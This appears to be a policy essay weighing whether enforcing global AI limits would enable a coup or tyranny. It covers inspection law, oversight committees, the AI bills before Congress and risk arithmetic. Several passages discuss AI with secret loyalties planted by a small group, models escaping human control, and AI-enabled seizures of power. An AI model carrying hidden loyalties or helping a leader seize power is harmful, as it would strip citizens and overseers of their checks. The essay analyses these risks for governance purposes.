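A state could also limit everyone else's AI while its own companies continued without a cap. It might use export controls and sanctions, and in extreme cases sabotage or military force. Its leaders could argue that a dictatorship would otherwise get the technology first.

Leaving frontier AI with several companies could preserve more domestic checks on power than a single national project. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, June 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other in capabilities. If that remained true, the president would have to win over or coerce several companies. Any one of them could tell a court what the White House had requested, or keep selling comparable AI to newspapers and opposition parties.

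Protecting the lead would tend to weaken those checks. A model released publicly at home would soon reach other countries, so officials would want to restrict who could use it. They might watch employees with foreign contacts and ask companies to reserve their best systems for the government. Each measure would have a plausible security reason, but together they could leave the president with exclusive access to the best systems.

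Countries subject to this policing would also have reason to steal models or attack data centres. The president could use such a confrontation to rush loyal AI into the armed forces or claim emergency powers. Because the threat would be partly real, judges and legislators would find it harder to object.

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that someone builds superintelligence this century and that it reliably does what its controllers want. More than half of that risk comes from scenarios that involve a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocratic state pulling ahead of democratic ones in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Keeping AI from autocracies should make the first route less likely but could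 make the second easier.

These figures come from the writer's intuition and a simple model that also relies on intuitive guesses. Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was roughly 10%, but called the figure "very made up". Neither forecast shows which way of limiting AI would be safest.

### Keeping foreign rivals from catching up

Someone who takes over the enforcing state's government would gain control of that country, as in any coup, and might also gain the power to withhold chips from other countries, inspect their data centres and disable foreign AI projects. Other governments may have accepted these powers because they trusted the enforcing state's previous leaders.

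That would give people more reason to seize power in the enforcing state. In a post about its report, Forethought argues that a person who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the leading AI country first. Davidson told AXRP that a dictator there could make its companies charge foreigners extortionate prices for AI, which competition between American companies would otherwise keep down.

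Holding back AI development in the rest of the world would also make the coup harder to reverse. Exiles and foreign journalists could not use better AI to expose the regime. Foreign governments would have less to bargain with, and the dictator would not have to worry about rivals overtaking a badly run country. In the 1980s, by contrast, the Soviet Union's economic and technological lag behind the West helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to attempt reforms.

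Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case. The first project to build AGI would decide whom the system obeyed. If the system then improved itself very quickly, the project might be able to disarm other countries, stop them from building their own AGI and become a world government in practice. The note favours having several democracies control AGI because the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

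It also says that other countries might restrain a leading state by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition that already included the whole chip supply chain would be less vulnerable to such threats. So although an international project would be harder for one leader to capture, outsiders would have more trouble stopping anyone who did capture it.

Under a ban that the United States and China enforced together, an American president would inherit only half of the system, because China would keep its own inspectors, chips and intelligence agencies. The president would also have no lead in AI to protect, unless an illegal project had already created one.

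Another strong advantage of a binding ban over rules about who may use frontier AI is that a president cannot steal or retrain a model that nobody has built. While the ban holds, this advantage probably outweighs the danger that someone captures the enforcer. But it depends on a second power being able to check that the enforcer obeys the ban. If one state policed the world and nobody could inspect it, that state could secretly build frontier AI and use the ban to keep a monopoly on it.

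### How far away the capabilities are

In April 2025, Forethought wrote that AI would need capabilities "far beyond those we see today" to notably increase the risk of a coup. By December 2026, that description still fit some of these capabilities but not others.

The change is clearest in hacking. In spring 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws and carry out multi-step attacks. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and gave access to its own staff, a few customers and organisations that maintained important software. This let defenders repair flaws first, but it also meant one company chose who could use a capability relevant to a coup.

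A group skilled at hacking could disrupt communications or steal politicians' messages, which might help a coup that also had human supporters. But hacking alone would not give the group an army, because armed forces in 2026 still relied mainly on people. The military route to a coup in the 2025 report depends on widespread autonomous weapons.

AI's progress in political skills is harder to measure. In August 2025, Davidson told the AXRP podcast about two studies in which AI was nearly as persuasive as the most persuasive people. One tested AI on users of an online forum without their knowledge and was unlikely to be published. He expected AI to improve at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, because a developer can check a program immediately but may wait years to learn whether a political plan worked.

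Unreleased models add to the uncertainty. Developers often use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and by late 2026 the leading companies had stronger models than the public could use. Cotra's June comparison suggests that no company had a large lead at the time, but outsiders could not rule out a wider gap between unreleased models. A small group could therefore gain exclusive access to a stronger model before anyone else realised.

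Progress since 2025 also makes a ban less protective, because the draft would let people keep using current AI that is safe. A ban in 2025 would have stopped development before models like Mythos existed, while one that began in 2027 would start with models already very good at hacking. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more invasive measures. The enforcer would then have to decide who could run the strongest existing models, and a president who controlled that decision could reserve them for loyal officials.

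## Laws and institutions that could restrain the enforcer

A president who wanted to keep the strongest AI models for loyal officials, or to use a chip register against opponents, would have to get past the people who could refuse permission or see the evidence, who might include judges, legislators, outside evaluators and foreign inspectors. Executives usually get around them by controlling what they learn or whether they keep their jobs.

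### Inspection rules from chemical weapons law

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 is the nearest American model for treaty inspections of private property. It sets the terms on which international inspectors can visit chemical plants under the convention. The government must first ask the owner for consent. If the owner of a declared plant refuses a routine visit, officials need an administrative warrant. To get one, they mainly have to show that the law covers the plant and that they chose it by neutral criteria.

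If another country suspects a site of hiding weapons, it can request a "challenge inspection". If the site's owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant. A judge will grant one only on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a violation at that site.

The Act is also meant to limit inspections to their stated purpose. An FBI agent accompanies every visit, but employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace safety agency may not, so an inspection for nerve gas can't be used to check for pollution. An owner can sue the US government if inspectors steal trade secrets. The chair and the senior opposition member of a relevant congressional committee can each demand the information that companies supply.

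Similar rules for AI would make it hard to search companies at random or to use a chip inspection to look for unrelated offences. But the rules would depend on owners being willing to refuse a search, and a university that relied on federal grants might consent to one it thought unjustified.

The executive could also argue that it needs no warrant. The Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in a few "closely regulated" industries, such as gun dealing and mining. In 2015 it said it had recognised only four such industries, and it refused to add hotels. Data centres have no long history of close regulation, but a government that had kept inspectors in them for ten years would have a better argument.

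The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the US president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. This clause protects military secrets, but it would be dangerous in an AI law because a president could use it to keep foreign inspectors away from a secret AI project.

### How far a treaty law reaches

The 1998 Act also made it a crime to use a chemical weapon, and defined the term to cover almost any toxic chemical used to cause harm. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her friend pregnant. She put toxic chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the Act, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

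In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices sided with Bond. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that preventing chemical warfare did not require the government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard". The other three thought the law did cover Bond's conduct but that Congress had no power to pass such a provision.

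The decision would help a defendant charged under a vaguely worded statute. For example, a court might refuse to apply a ban on "work that advances towards superintelligence" to a student's class project. The decision would do little for the owner of 17 unregistered H100s if a statute plainly required registration above 16, because the majority asked only for a clear statement from Congress. Congress also would not need a treaty to justify such a law, because it can regulate interstate commerce and most AI chips cross state lines.

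The ruling also came almost seven years after prosecutors charged Bond, longer than her sentence. Precise definitions in the statute would protect people earlier, because officials would know which searches and charges a judge would reject.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946, with nine members from each chamber. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", including about secrets. Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers. From 1963, the commission's full annual budget also needed the committee's approval.

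The committee used this access well in 1960, when some members toured American nuclear bases in Europe. They found allied warplanes loaded with American nuclear weapons, sometimes guarded by a single American sentry. The committee pressed for better control, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the weapons in Europe. Legislators without clearances could not have discovered the problem, and generals had little reason to disclose it.

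But the committee also wanted more bombs, submarines and reactors. Several of its leading members, including Clinton Anderson of New Mexico and Henry Jackson of Washington, came from states with large nuclear sites. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued that the committee had come to share in making the executive's policy as well as overseeing it. Other legislators couldn't easily challenge the committee, because its members had most of the information.

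By the early 1970s, critics accused both the Atomic Energy Commission and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of neglecting reactor safety. Congress split up the commission in 1974, partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It abolished the joint committee in 1977.

A congressional committee overseeing AI enforcement would need access to secrets. Regular changes of membership could keep it from growing too close to the enforcement agency, and a second committee with the same information could compete with it. A president could still try to win over members by placing data centres in their states. The executive might also tell only a few congressional leaders about sensitive programmes. The law already lets the president limit notice of some covert operations to eight members of Congress. Those members can't consult their usual staff or warn their colleagues,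 so they have little power to object.

### Who may change the rules

Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, a technical body would interpret the limits on AI and propose changes to them. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee this body. The council would choose the body's director-general for a four-year term and could recall them at any time. Each government could veto the body's decisions.

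The director-general could make 30-day emergency changes to the training limits, the size of cluster that owners must declare, and the definition of restricted research. The council could amend the agreement itself by consensus. Other countries would receive an explanation but could not block the amendment.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring both the United States and China to agree before relaxing the limits protects against pressure to weaken them. The arrangement gives much less protection against limits that grow too broad. The draft doesn't specify who would cast the American vote, so the president probably would. The president and China's leader could then agree to prohibit a field of research that Congress had never discussed.

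American courts might not automatically enforce a decision that countries make under a treaty. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington held that American courts could not enforce as law the decisions that countries had later made under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It reached this conclusion partly because treating those decisions as law would let an international body make US law without Congress.

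The executive could get around that ruling if Congress had given a domestic agency power to adopt the new definition as its own regulation. Drug law already gives the attorney general a similar power to ban a new drug temporarily, which makes selling it a crime without a new vote in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991.

Congress would have to reserve some decisions for itself in the statute that carries out the agreement. The statute could let officials order work stopped for 30 days under an emergency change to the rules, but require a new law before anyone could go to prison for a violation. It could also require a vote in Congress before officials lowered the chip threshold or accepted an amendment. A right to cancel changes afterwards would be much weaker, because the president could veto the cancellation.

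The International Monetary Fund provides a precedent for controlling the American vote in an international body. Since 1945, the executive has needed a law from Congress before it can accept certain changes at the Fund, including amendments to its founding agreement. This requirement has restrained the executive, but it has also delayed changes. Governments agreed on a major reform in 2010 that did not take effect until Congress approved it in December 2015.

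A five-year delay on changes could make a limit ineffective if it has to be updated as training gets cheaper. Applying the delay only to permanent changes would reduce the problem, but a president might renew the same temporary change every month, so the statute would have to forbid that explicitly.

### The AI bills before Congress

A single agency that wrote the rules, tested the models and punished violations could hide its mistakes or favouritism. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they divide the other jobs differently. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would also give the department a role.

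| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government could block one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from three House members | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Order from the commerce secretary | Remain in force |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Refusal of the approval needed before release | Remain in force |
| FRONTIER Act, as Representative Lori Trahan revised it | Independent organisations | Action by the new regulator | Remain in force |
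| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | Court order, if the department asks for one | Many lose force |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to enforcing a limit on AI. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It would also give one department the power to set standards, test models and block them. Government evaluators would not depend on AI companies for their pay, but they would work for the executive branch that wanted to use their findings.

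Most of the SAFE Act's measures would start only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary would almost immediately receive emergency powers to halt AI work. For over a year, the secretary could therefore stop a company's AI work without most of the testing system in place.

Under the other two bills, an outside organisation could contradict the government's account of a model. But if the same regulator licensed these organisations, it could threaten the licence of any that disagreed. If the companies paid the organisations, the organisations would also have a reason to be lenient.

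#### When a judge becomes involved

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, shows how a law might combine speed with court review. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could have suspended work on a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days. A final order would have lasted 90 days and required a written finding, with a new finding for each renewal.

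A company ordered to stop could have asked for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have had to justify the order, and then gone to federal court. Congress would have received a copy of every order. Even so, a provisional order followed by a final one could have stopped a company for 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding. A small developer might run out of money by then.

The July version also made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Without such a clause, a president who disliked the safeguards in one law could use another with weaker review. Rep. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Another bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Law360's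 *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to make its case in federal court before the government could block a model, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm to the developer, its users and the public from blocking the model.

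This would strongly protect a company from an executive that wanted to punish it, but it would also make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim cites critics who object that the draft doesn't require the judge to weigh the harm from leaving the model available, and that evaluators who face no official standards would compete to offer the easiest audit. The draft would also override state laws, leaving fewer officials able to act when the federal government did not. Anthropic has said that it will revise the wording on state law.

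A judge would usually have time to hear both sides before the enforcer halted a training run. A model that was already helping people attack hospitals would justify an immediate order, but the order could lapse within a few days unless a judge extended it. That would prevent most of the abuse that a 135-day suspension makes possible.

The executive is already acting without these bills. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration does now. They report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A statute would give the government more secure authority to refuse a release, but it could also set the grounds for refusal and a process for companies to appeal.

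### Foreign inspectors and the evidence they find

American officials might hide an AI project from Congress and the courts, but Chinese inspectors would have strong reason to look for it. The draft agreement would let them into American data centres, where they would act as a check on the president, who couldn't fire them.

The check is weakest at undeclared sites. A country could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States could veto an inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of that convention's council vote to stop it within 12 hours. That rule would be safer for AI, though no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

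The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If a country had 5,000 sites big enough to matter, these inspections could cover at most 0.4% of them annually, so inspectors would need good intelligence to choose the right ones.

Even if inspectors found a secret project, its own country's legislature might not hear about it. Intelligence agencies commonly follow a "third-party rule", which forbids them to share a foreign partner's information without its consent. Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body's research division might adapt such practices to protect private information, but acknowledge that the rule can keep information even from oversight bodies.

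A German parliamentary inquiry asked to see a list of search terms that the NSA had given to German intelligence. The government refused because the United States had not agreed, as the third-party rule requires before a foreign service's information is shared. The Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in 2016. In a different case in 2020, the same court ruled that the legislature must design intelligence oversight so that this rule can't obstruct it.

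An AI agreement could name each country's oversight committee and a court as authorised recipients of reports of violations. Otherwise the American and Chinese governments would both learn about a violation and could bargain over it in private. China might keep quiet about an American project in return for American silence about its own. The draft agreement lets the technical body's director-general publish details of its reviews of AI models to reduce the risk of extinction, but the two governments could recall a director-general who embarrassed them.

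### Safeguards against a coup

Warrants and hearings restrain an executive that still obeys judges. Forethought also recommends safeguards against a leader who might not. These include having armed forces buy AI from several providers, so that a single company's hidden loyalty could not affect every weapon, and preventing any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup.

The second rule may conflict with the US Constitution, which makes the president commander-in-chief. Congress could instead pay only for weapons designed not to operate inside the country without congressional authorisation, although a president might challenge that too. The executive would also choose the suppliers and could exclude the least obedient, much as the Pentagon used a security label against Anthropic when the company would not drop its restrictions.

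Forethought wants developers to **share their most capable AI** with several independent groups, and legislatures to build their own technical expertise. A congressional committee with the same models as the White House could test a president's claim that a system was too dangerous for anyone else to use. A court could use such a model to look for political patterns in thousands of search records. Presidents could try to prevent this by classifying the models and denying clearances to the staff who would run them. Congress has also neglected its own expertise, closing its Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year, in 1995.

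**Audits** would look for secret loyalties in a model's training data and code as well as in its behaviour. Forethought says security should also be strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from tampering with the model. In government, how well audits work depends largely on who can fire the auditors. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

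Auditors at the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would be harder to remove. Its head serves a 15-year term, and by law only Congress can end it early. But in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The office could therefore examine a government AI system and report a hidden loyalty, but it could not order the system switched off.

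**Whistleblower channels** help when an abuse is visible only from inside. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found the complaint credible and urgent, which gave the director of national intelligence seven days to send it to Congress. The acting director held it back on legal advice. In September the inspector general told Congress that a complaint existed, and legislators obtained it later that month.

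The channel worked because two officials were willing to risk their careers, and Trump fired the inspector general the following April. An AI law could let staff go directly to the committees, and could protect people who report political misuse of the chip register as well as those who report forbidden training. These protections would help less if AI did most of the agency's work, because fewer people would be there to report abuses.

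Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless other risks make one necessary, and to put safeguards against a coup in place before any such project begins. Timing matters for all these safeguards because even powerful leaders have reason to limit one another before anyone knows who will control the strongest AI. The eventual winner would have less reason to accept limits.

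### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a power unless the legislature votes to keep it, so officials would not retain emergency powers simply because nobody had a majority to repeal them. The executive can weaken the deadline by attaching renewal to a popular bill, or by obtaining long approvals just before the law lapses, as has happened with American surveillance law.

A treaty would make it harder to let a law lapse. If Congress stopped requiring owners to declare their clusters, the United States would soon breach the draft agreement. The draft lets countries use sabotage or military force as a last resort against activities that break certain rules and aim at superintelligence. A president could therefore warn legislators that a vote against renewal might provoke an attack.

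The draft agreement calls for a review conference every three years. Congress could have its enforcement law expire a year after each conference, which would leave time to negotiate changes before a renewal vote. The law should also require officials to delete the chip register and the files on researchers if it lapses. Otherwise, the executive would lose the right to collect new information but keep years of information it had already collected.

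### A search of a university cluster

Suppose Congress has enacted the draft's limits, with inspection rules copied from the 1998 chemical weapons law. An allied intelligence service tells the FBI that a researcher at an American university is using 24 undeclared H100s for a forbidden project. The ally will not let the FBI reveal the source. The university says the chips are for weather forecasting and that it forgot to register them.

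At the draft's assumed speed, 24 chips would take about five days to reach the level that needs permission and 16 months to reach the banned level. The FBI therefore has time to ask a judge. It could try to get in by any of four routes:

| Route | Who approves | What the university learns | How it can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The university | What the FBI chooses to say | Refuse |
| Ordinary search warrant | A federal judge | The warrant and a list of what agents took, but perhaps not the evidence behind it | Usually only after the search |
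| Secret foreign intelligence order | The attorney general and a judge of the surveillance court | Usually nothing | Usually only if the government uses the evidence in a case |
| Challenge inspection that another country requests | The American and Chinese governments, plus a judge if the university refuses | Written notice and the other country's reasons | Refuse entry, so that officials need a warrant |

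An ordinary warrant would be the natural choice. The judge can accept an anonymous tip if other facts, such as sales records or the building's electricity use, make it believable. The FBI should have to show why it thinks the university broke the law, and a late registration form alone might justify a fine rather than a search.

The FBI could not get a secret order against the whole university just because chips were missing from a register, since the target has to be a foreign power or its agent. It might get one if the researcher appeared to be working for a foreign government. Agents could then copy the cluster's files without the university's knowledge. Those files would include patient records from a medical team that shared the machine, and the patients would not find out.

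Congress would not automatically hear about the search, and the third-party rule might keep the tip itself from the committees. But if the agency reported its findings to the technical body, the draft would require that body to pass them to the American and Chinese governments. Chinese officials could then learn what the FBI had found on an American campus before the university's own senator did. A better law would require notice to the chair and the senior opposition member of the oversight committee within a few days.

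Now suppose the tip is weak and the FBI is really interested in the researcher because he or she advises an opposition candidate. A judge who sees only the government's application may not notice. The law lets a defendant challenge a warrant that rests on deliberate or reckless falsehoods, but the researcher would have trouble proving any without seeing the application. Congress could let a lawyer with a security clearance read the file and argue against the search. It created a panel of such lawyers for the surveillance court in 2015, although in most cases the judges decide when to consult them.

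The FBI has misled judges about someone with political connections. In 2016 and 2017, the surveillance court approved four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in them. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email so that it said Page had not been a source for the CIA. The inspector general could find these problems because his staff read the underlying files and interviewed the agents. If the enforcer searched a university, a similar review would probably come years later, and only if the president had not already replaced the inspector general.

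## Whether enforcing limits concentrates more power than leaving AI unlimited

Courts and legislatures might fail to restrain a state that enforces a global limit on AI, but they might also fail to restrain a company or government that built superintelligence if there were no limit. Critics of a limit think the enforcer would threaten freedom more than unlimited AI would, and supporters think the opposite. Which side is right depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control.

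### Why critics fear an enforcer

The economist Bryan Caplan made a general version of the critics' argument in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian states did not last long. Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died.

Caplan thinks succession is the main obstacle to a lasting totalitarian state. Its future leaders have to learn from freer countries to avoid falling behind them, and what they learn may weaken their belief in the system. A world government would have no freer rivals, so it could keep its future leaders isolated.

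Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more, according to Econlib (2008). If the risk is the same every year, that is about 0.5% a century. He warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the reason for creating a world government, but said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, builds on his argument and puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at "far less than 50%", even if a world government already existed.

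The AI researcher Nora Belrose gave a much higher figure in the 2023 debate on an AI pause. Belrose opposed a global pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), arguing that governments would probably fail to achieve one and that success would be dangerous. In a comment on 21 September 2023, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if efforts to stop AI worked. Belrose put the risk of an existential catastrophe from alignment failure at only 1–2%. Belrose called the tyranny figure a "ballpark" and does not appear to have published a later one.

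David Manheim, another participant, objected that the estimate did not specify what kind of enforcement it assumed, because a new world body with its own military powers would be much more dangerous than an ordinary treaty with inspections by several countries. Belrose thought the ordinary treaty had some chance of working, but that a pause would very likely need global governance and that most of the tyranny risk came from this.

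Manheim also pointed out that treaties have mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship. This is good evidence that states can police a dangerous technology without merging, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because nuclear treaties let several powers keep their weapons and never had to cover ordinary businesses that own a few dozen chips.

The main proposals since then do not call for a world government. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, the United States and China would share control and each would police its own territory. They would remain rivals, so Caplan's argument about succession applies less to the draft than to a single world state. Belrose's 30–40% is probably too high for such a treaty, but nobody can reliably calculate the right figure.

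### Why supporters fear unlimited AI more

Scher and colleagues argue that the current path carries "far greater" authoritarian risk than their draft agreement. If a private company, possibly with government help, built a superintelligence that obeyed it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks a similar concern among the world's most pressing problems, despite high uncertainty about its size and possible solutions.

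Scher and colleagues do not estimate the chance of tyranny with or without the agreement they propose. When they put the number of people in control at one to ten, they assume that one developer gets far ahead and that no court, government or group of employees can restrain its leaders. If several companies stayed within a few months of each other, more people would share control.

Their argument also conflicts somewhat with their pessimism about alignment. Nobody can rule the world through a superintelligence that has escaped human control. Someone who thinks such an escape is 80% likely can therefore believe there is at most a 20% chance that people will use superintelligence to impose a tyranny. The agreement's risk of tyranny would then have to be well below 20% for unlimited AI to carry a far greater one.

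### The comparison as an inequality

Let *T* be the chance of lasting tyranny and *A* the chance of a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI. The subscript 1 means that governments enforce a limit, and 0 means that they do not. Enforcement lowers the total risk only if:

*T*₁ + *A*₁ < *T*₀ + *A*₀

Rearranging the terms gives:

*T*₁ − *T*₀ < *A*₀ − *A*₁

Enforcement is justified only if it adds less tyranny risk than the AI risk it removes. For someone who shares Belrose's view of alignment, enforcement can remove at most one or two percentage points of AI risk, so the added tyranny risk must be smaller than that. For someone who thinks enforcement would cut AI risk from 20% to 5%, the limit is 15 points.

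The table puts the risk of tyranny under enforcement at 35%, the middle of Belrose's range. It assumes that enforcement removes all AI risk, which favours enforcement. Belrose gave no figure for the risk of tyranny without a pause, so three rows set it at zero, which favours the critics.

| AI risk without limits | Tyranny risk without limits | Break-even tyranny risk under enforcement | Result if that risk is 35% |
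|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% | Enforcement is worse by 33.5 points |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | Enforcement is worse by 15 points |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | Enforcement is better by 15 points |
| 1.5% | 22.7% | 24.2% | Enforcement is worse by 10.8 points |
| 20% | 18.4% | 38.4% | Enforcement is better by 3.4 points |

The 20% figure is a 2023 estimate by Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, which Scher and colleagues quote. They also cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. The 50% figure is only an illustration.

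The last two rows use the writer nonplus's estimate of a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. That estimate assumes AI obeys its controllers, so the table multiplies it by the chance that AI does not escape control.

At a 35% tyranny risk, even Bengio's estimate does not justify enforcement unless unlimited AI also carries a substantial risk of tyranny. Enforcement would lose its advantage in the last row if it left an AI risk of 5%, which would make it worse by 1.6 points. Bengio and Amodei may have counted tyranny as a catastrophe, in which case the row includes some futures twice.

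Enforcement looks much better if the risk of tyranny is lower. If a treaty with inspections carried a 10% risk of tyranny, it would reduce the total risk in every row except the first, even if it left a 5% risk from AI. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what would happen, as Manheim concluded after the 2023 debate. People who agreed on the probabilities would often agree on the policy.

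### What the inequality leaves out

**The severity of tyranny.** The formula treats a lasting tyranny as exactly as bad as an AI catastrophe, which might kill everyone. If tyranny were half as bad, a 35% risk of it would count as 17.5 points, and enforcement would be slightly better in the second row instead of 15 points worse. The formula also doesn't account for milder cases, such as a country with rigged elections and a frightened press, which could still be much freer than Stalin's Soviet Union.

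People can recover from some tyrannies but not from extinction. Recovery is more likely if other countries stay free, so a tyranny confined to the enforcing state would probably be easier to reverse than a worldwide one, unless that state also controlled everyone else's access to AI.

The risk from enforcing limits depends partly on how long they last. If enforcement added a 1% chance of tyranny each year, the risk would reach about 5% after five years and 26% after 30. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce AI risk substantially. Someone could reasonably support five years of enforcement and oppose 30.

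A decades-long halt would also carry risks that the formula leaves out. In *Pause For Thought*, his 2023 review of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guessed that there was about a 20% chance of AI destroying the world. But he guessed that if people never got advanced AI, there was a greater than 50% chance of catastrophe or severe decline within 100 years, most likely from engineered diseases. He therefore preferred short, carefully designed pauses.

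**The chance that enforcement fails.** Belrose's 30–40% applies only if a pause works, and Belrose expected most attempts to fail. If *p* is the chance of success, *B* the reduction in total risk from success, and *F* the extra risk from a failed attempt, trying is worthwhile only if:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Suppose an attempt to enforce limits has a 20% chance of success, and success would cut the total risk by ten percentage points. The attempt is then worthwhile only if failure would add less than 2.5 points.

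A failed attempt to limit AI could add risk. Belrose expected less careful researchers to move to countries without a pause, and illegal laboratories to rent computing there. Capabilities might also jump when developers resumed training on better hardware. The domestic powers created for a treaty could also outlast it. If China withdrew, Congress might keep the chip register and the informants, leaving Americans with a stronger security state and little protection from dangerous AI.

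### Whether states would abandon a pause first

Alexander called fears of world dictatorship "silly" in 2023. He thought a global treaty was much more likely to go unsigned or fail. He expected voters who disliked AI to stop supporting a ban once it affected their laptops or required their country to give up sovereignty.

Matthew Barnett, another critic of a long pause, replied that Alexander was already predicting rising totalitarianism in a world without AI, so he could not dismiss a sloppy global ban as too strange to happen. Alexander conceded that if AI did something extreme, such as launching nuclear weapons, frightened governments might overreact and move towards a police state.

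Public resistance would protect people mainly from restrictions they could see. Secret surveillance might continue unnoticed, as the bulk collection of Americans' phone records did.

Supporters of a pause cannot assume that it would collapse in time to save freedom and also last long enough to prevent superintelligence. If governments would drop the pause before it became oppressive, it poses less risk of tyranny but also removes less AI risk.

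### Surveillance that already exists

Scher and colleagues note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Alexander makes a similar argument in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), where he defends Plan A, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while AI continues to improve under a rising limit.

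Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. Alexander compares this to the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall, which require drug factories and pharmacies to keep records and undergo inspections. Those rules annoy doctors and patients but have not created a police state. He estimates that chipmaking would move from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden.

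He also gives examples of monitoring that few people protest. In January 2026, the Trump administration required chipmakers selling certain chips to China to verify their customers' identities. OpenAI reviews some conversations that suggest violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to report one user to the police, and the company's leaders decided against it months before that user killed eight people in Canada.

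Existing surveillance matters because the inequality includes only the tyranny risk that enforcement adds. If banks and AI companies already collect sensitive information, a government that wants to abuse it has less need for a chip treaty. But new powers can make old ones more dangerous. An official with bank records, conversation logs and a register of AI chips could learn more about an opponent than from any one source alone.

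The comparison with medicines works well for chip factories but poorly for data centres. A drug inspector counts pills and checks locks but does not hear what patients tell their doctors. An official with access to the data passing through AI chips might learn what millions of people were asking AI for help with.

### The machinery that Plan A would create

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a July 2026 critique of Plan A, says that taps on optical cables would give governments physical access to unencrypted AI data. Because Plan A forecasts that nearly all of society will depend on AI, governments could use this access to read business plans, political strategies and private conversations. Describing the plan as ordinary industrial regulation omits this access.

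Plan A includes a promise called zero data retention, under which companies do not store what users type. But its limits on AI computing leave little room for that promise:

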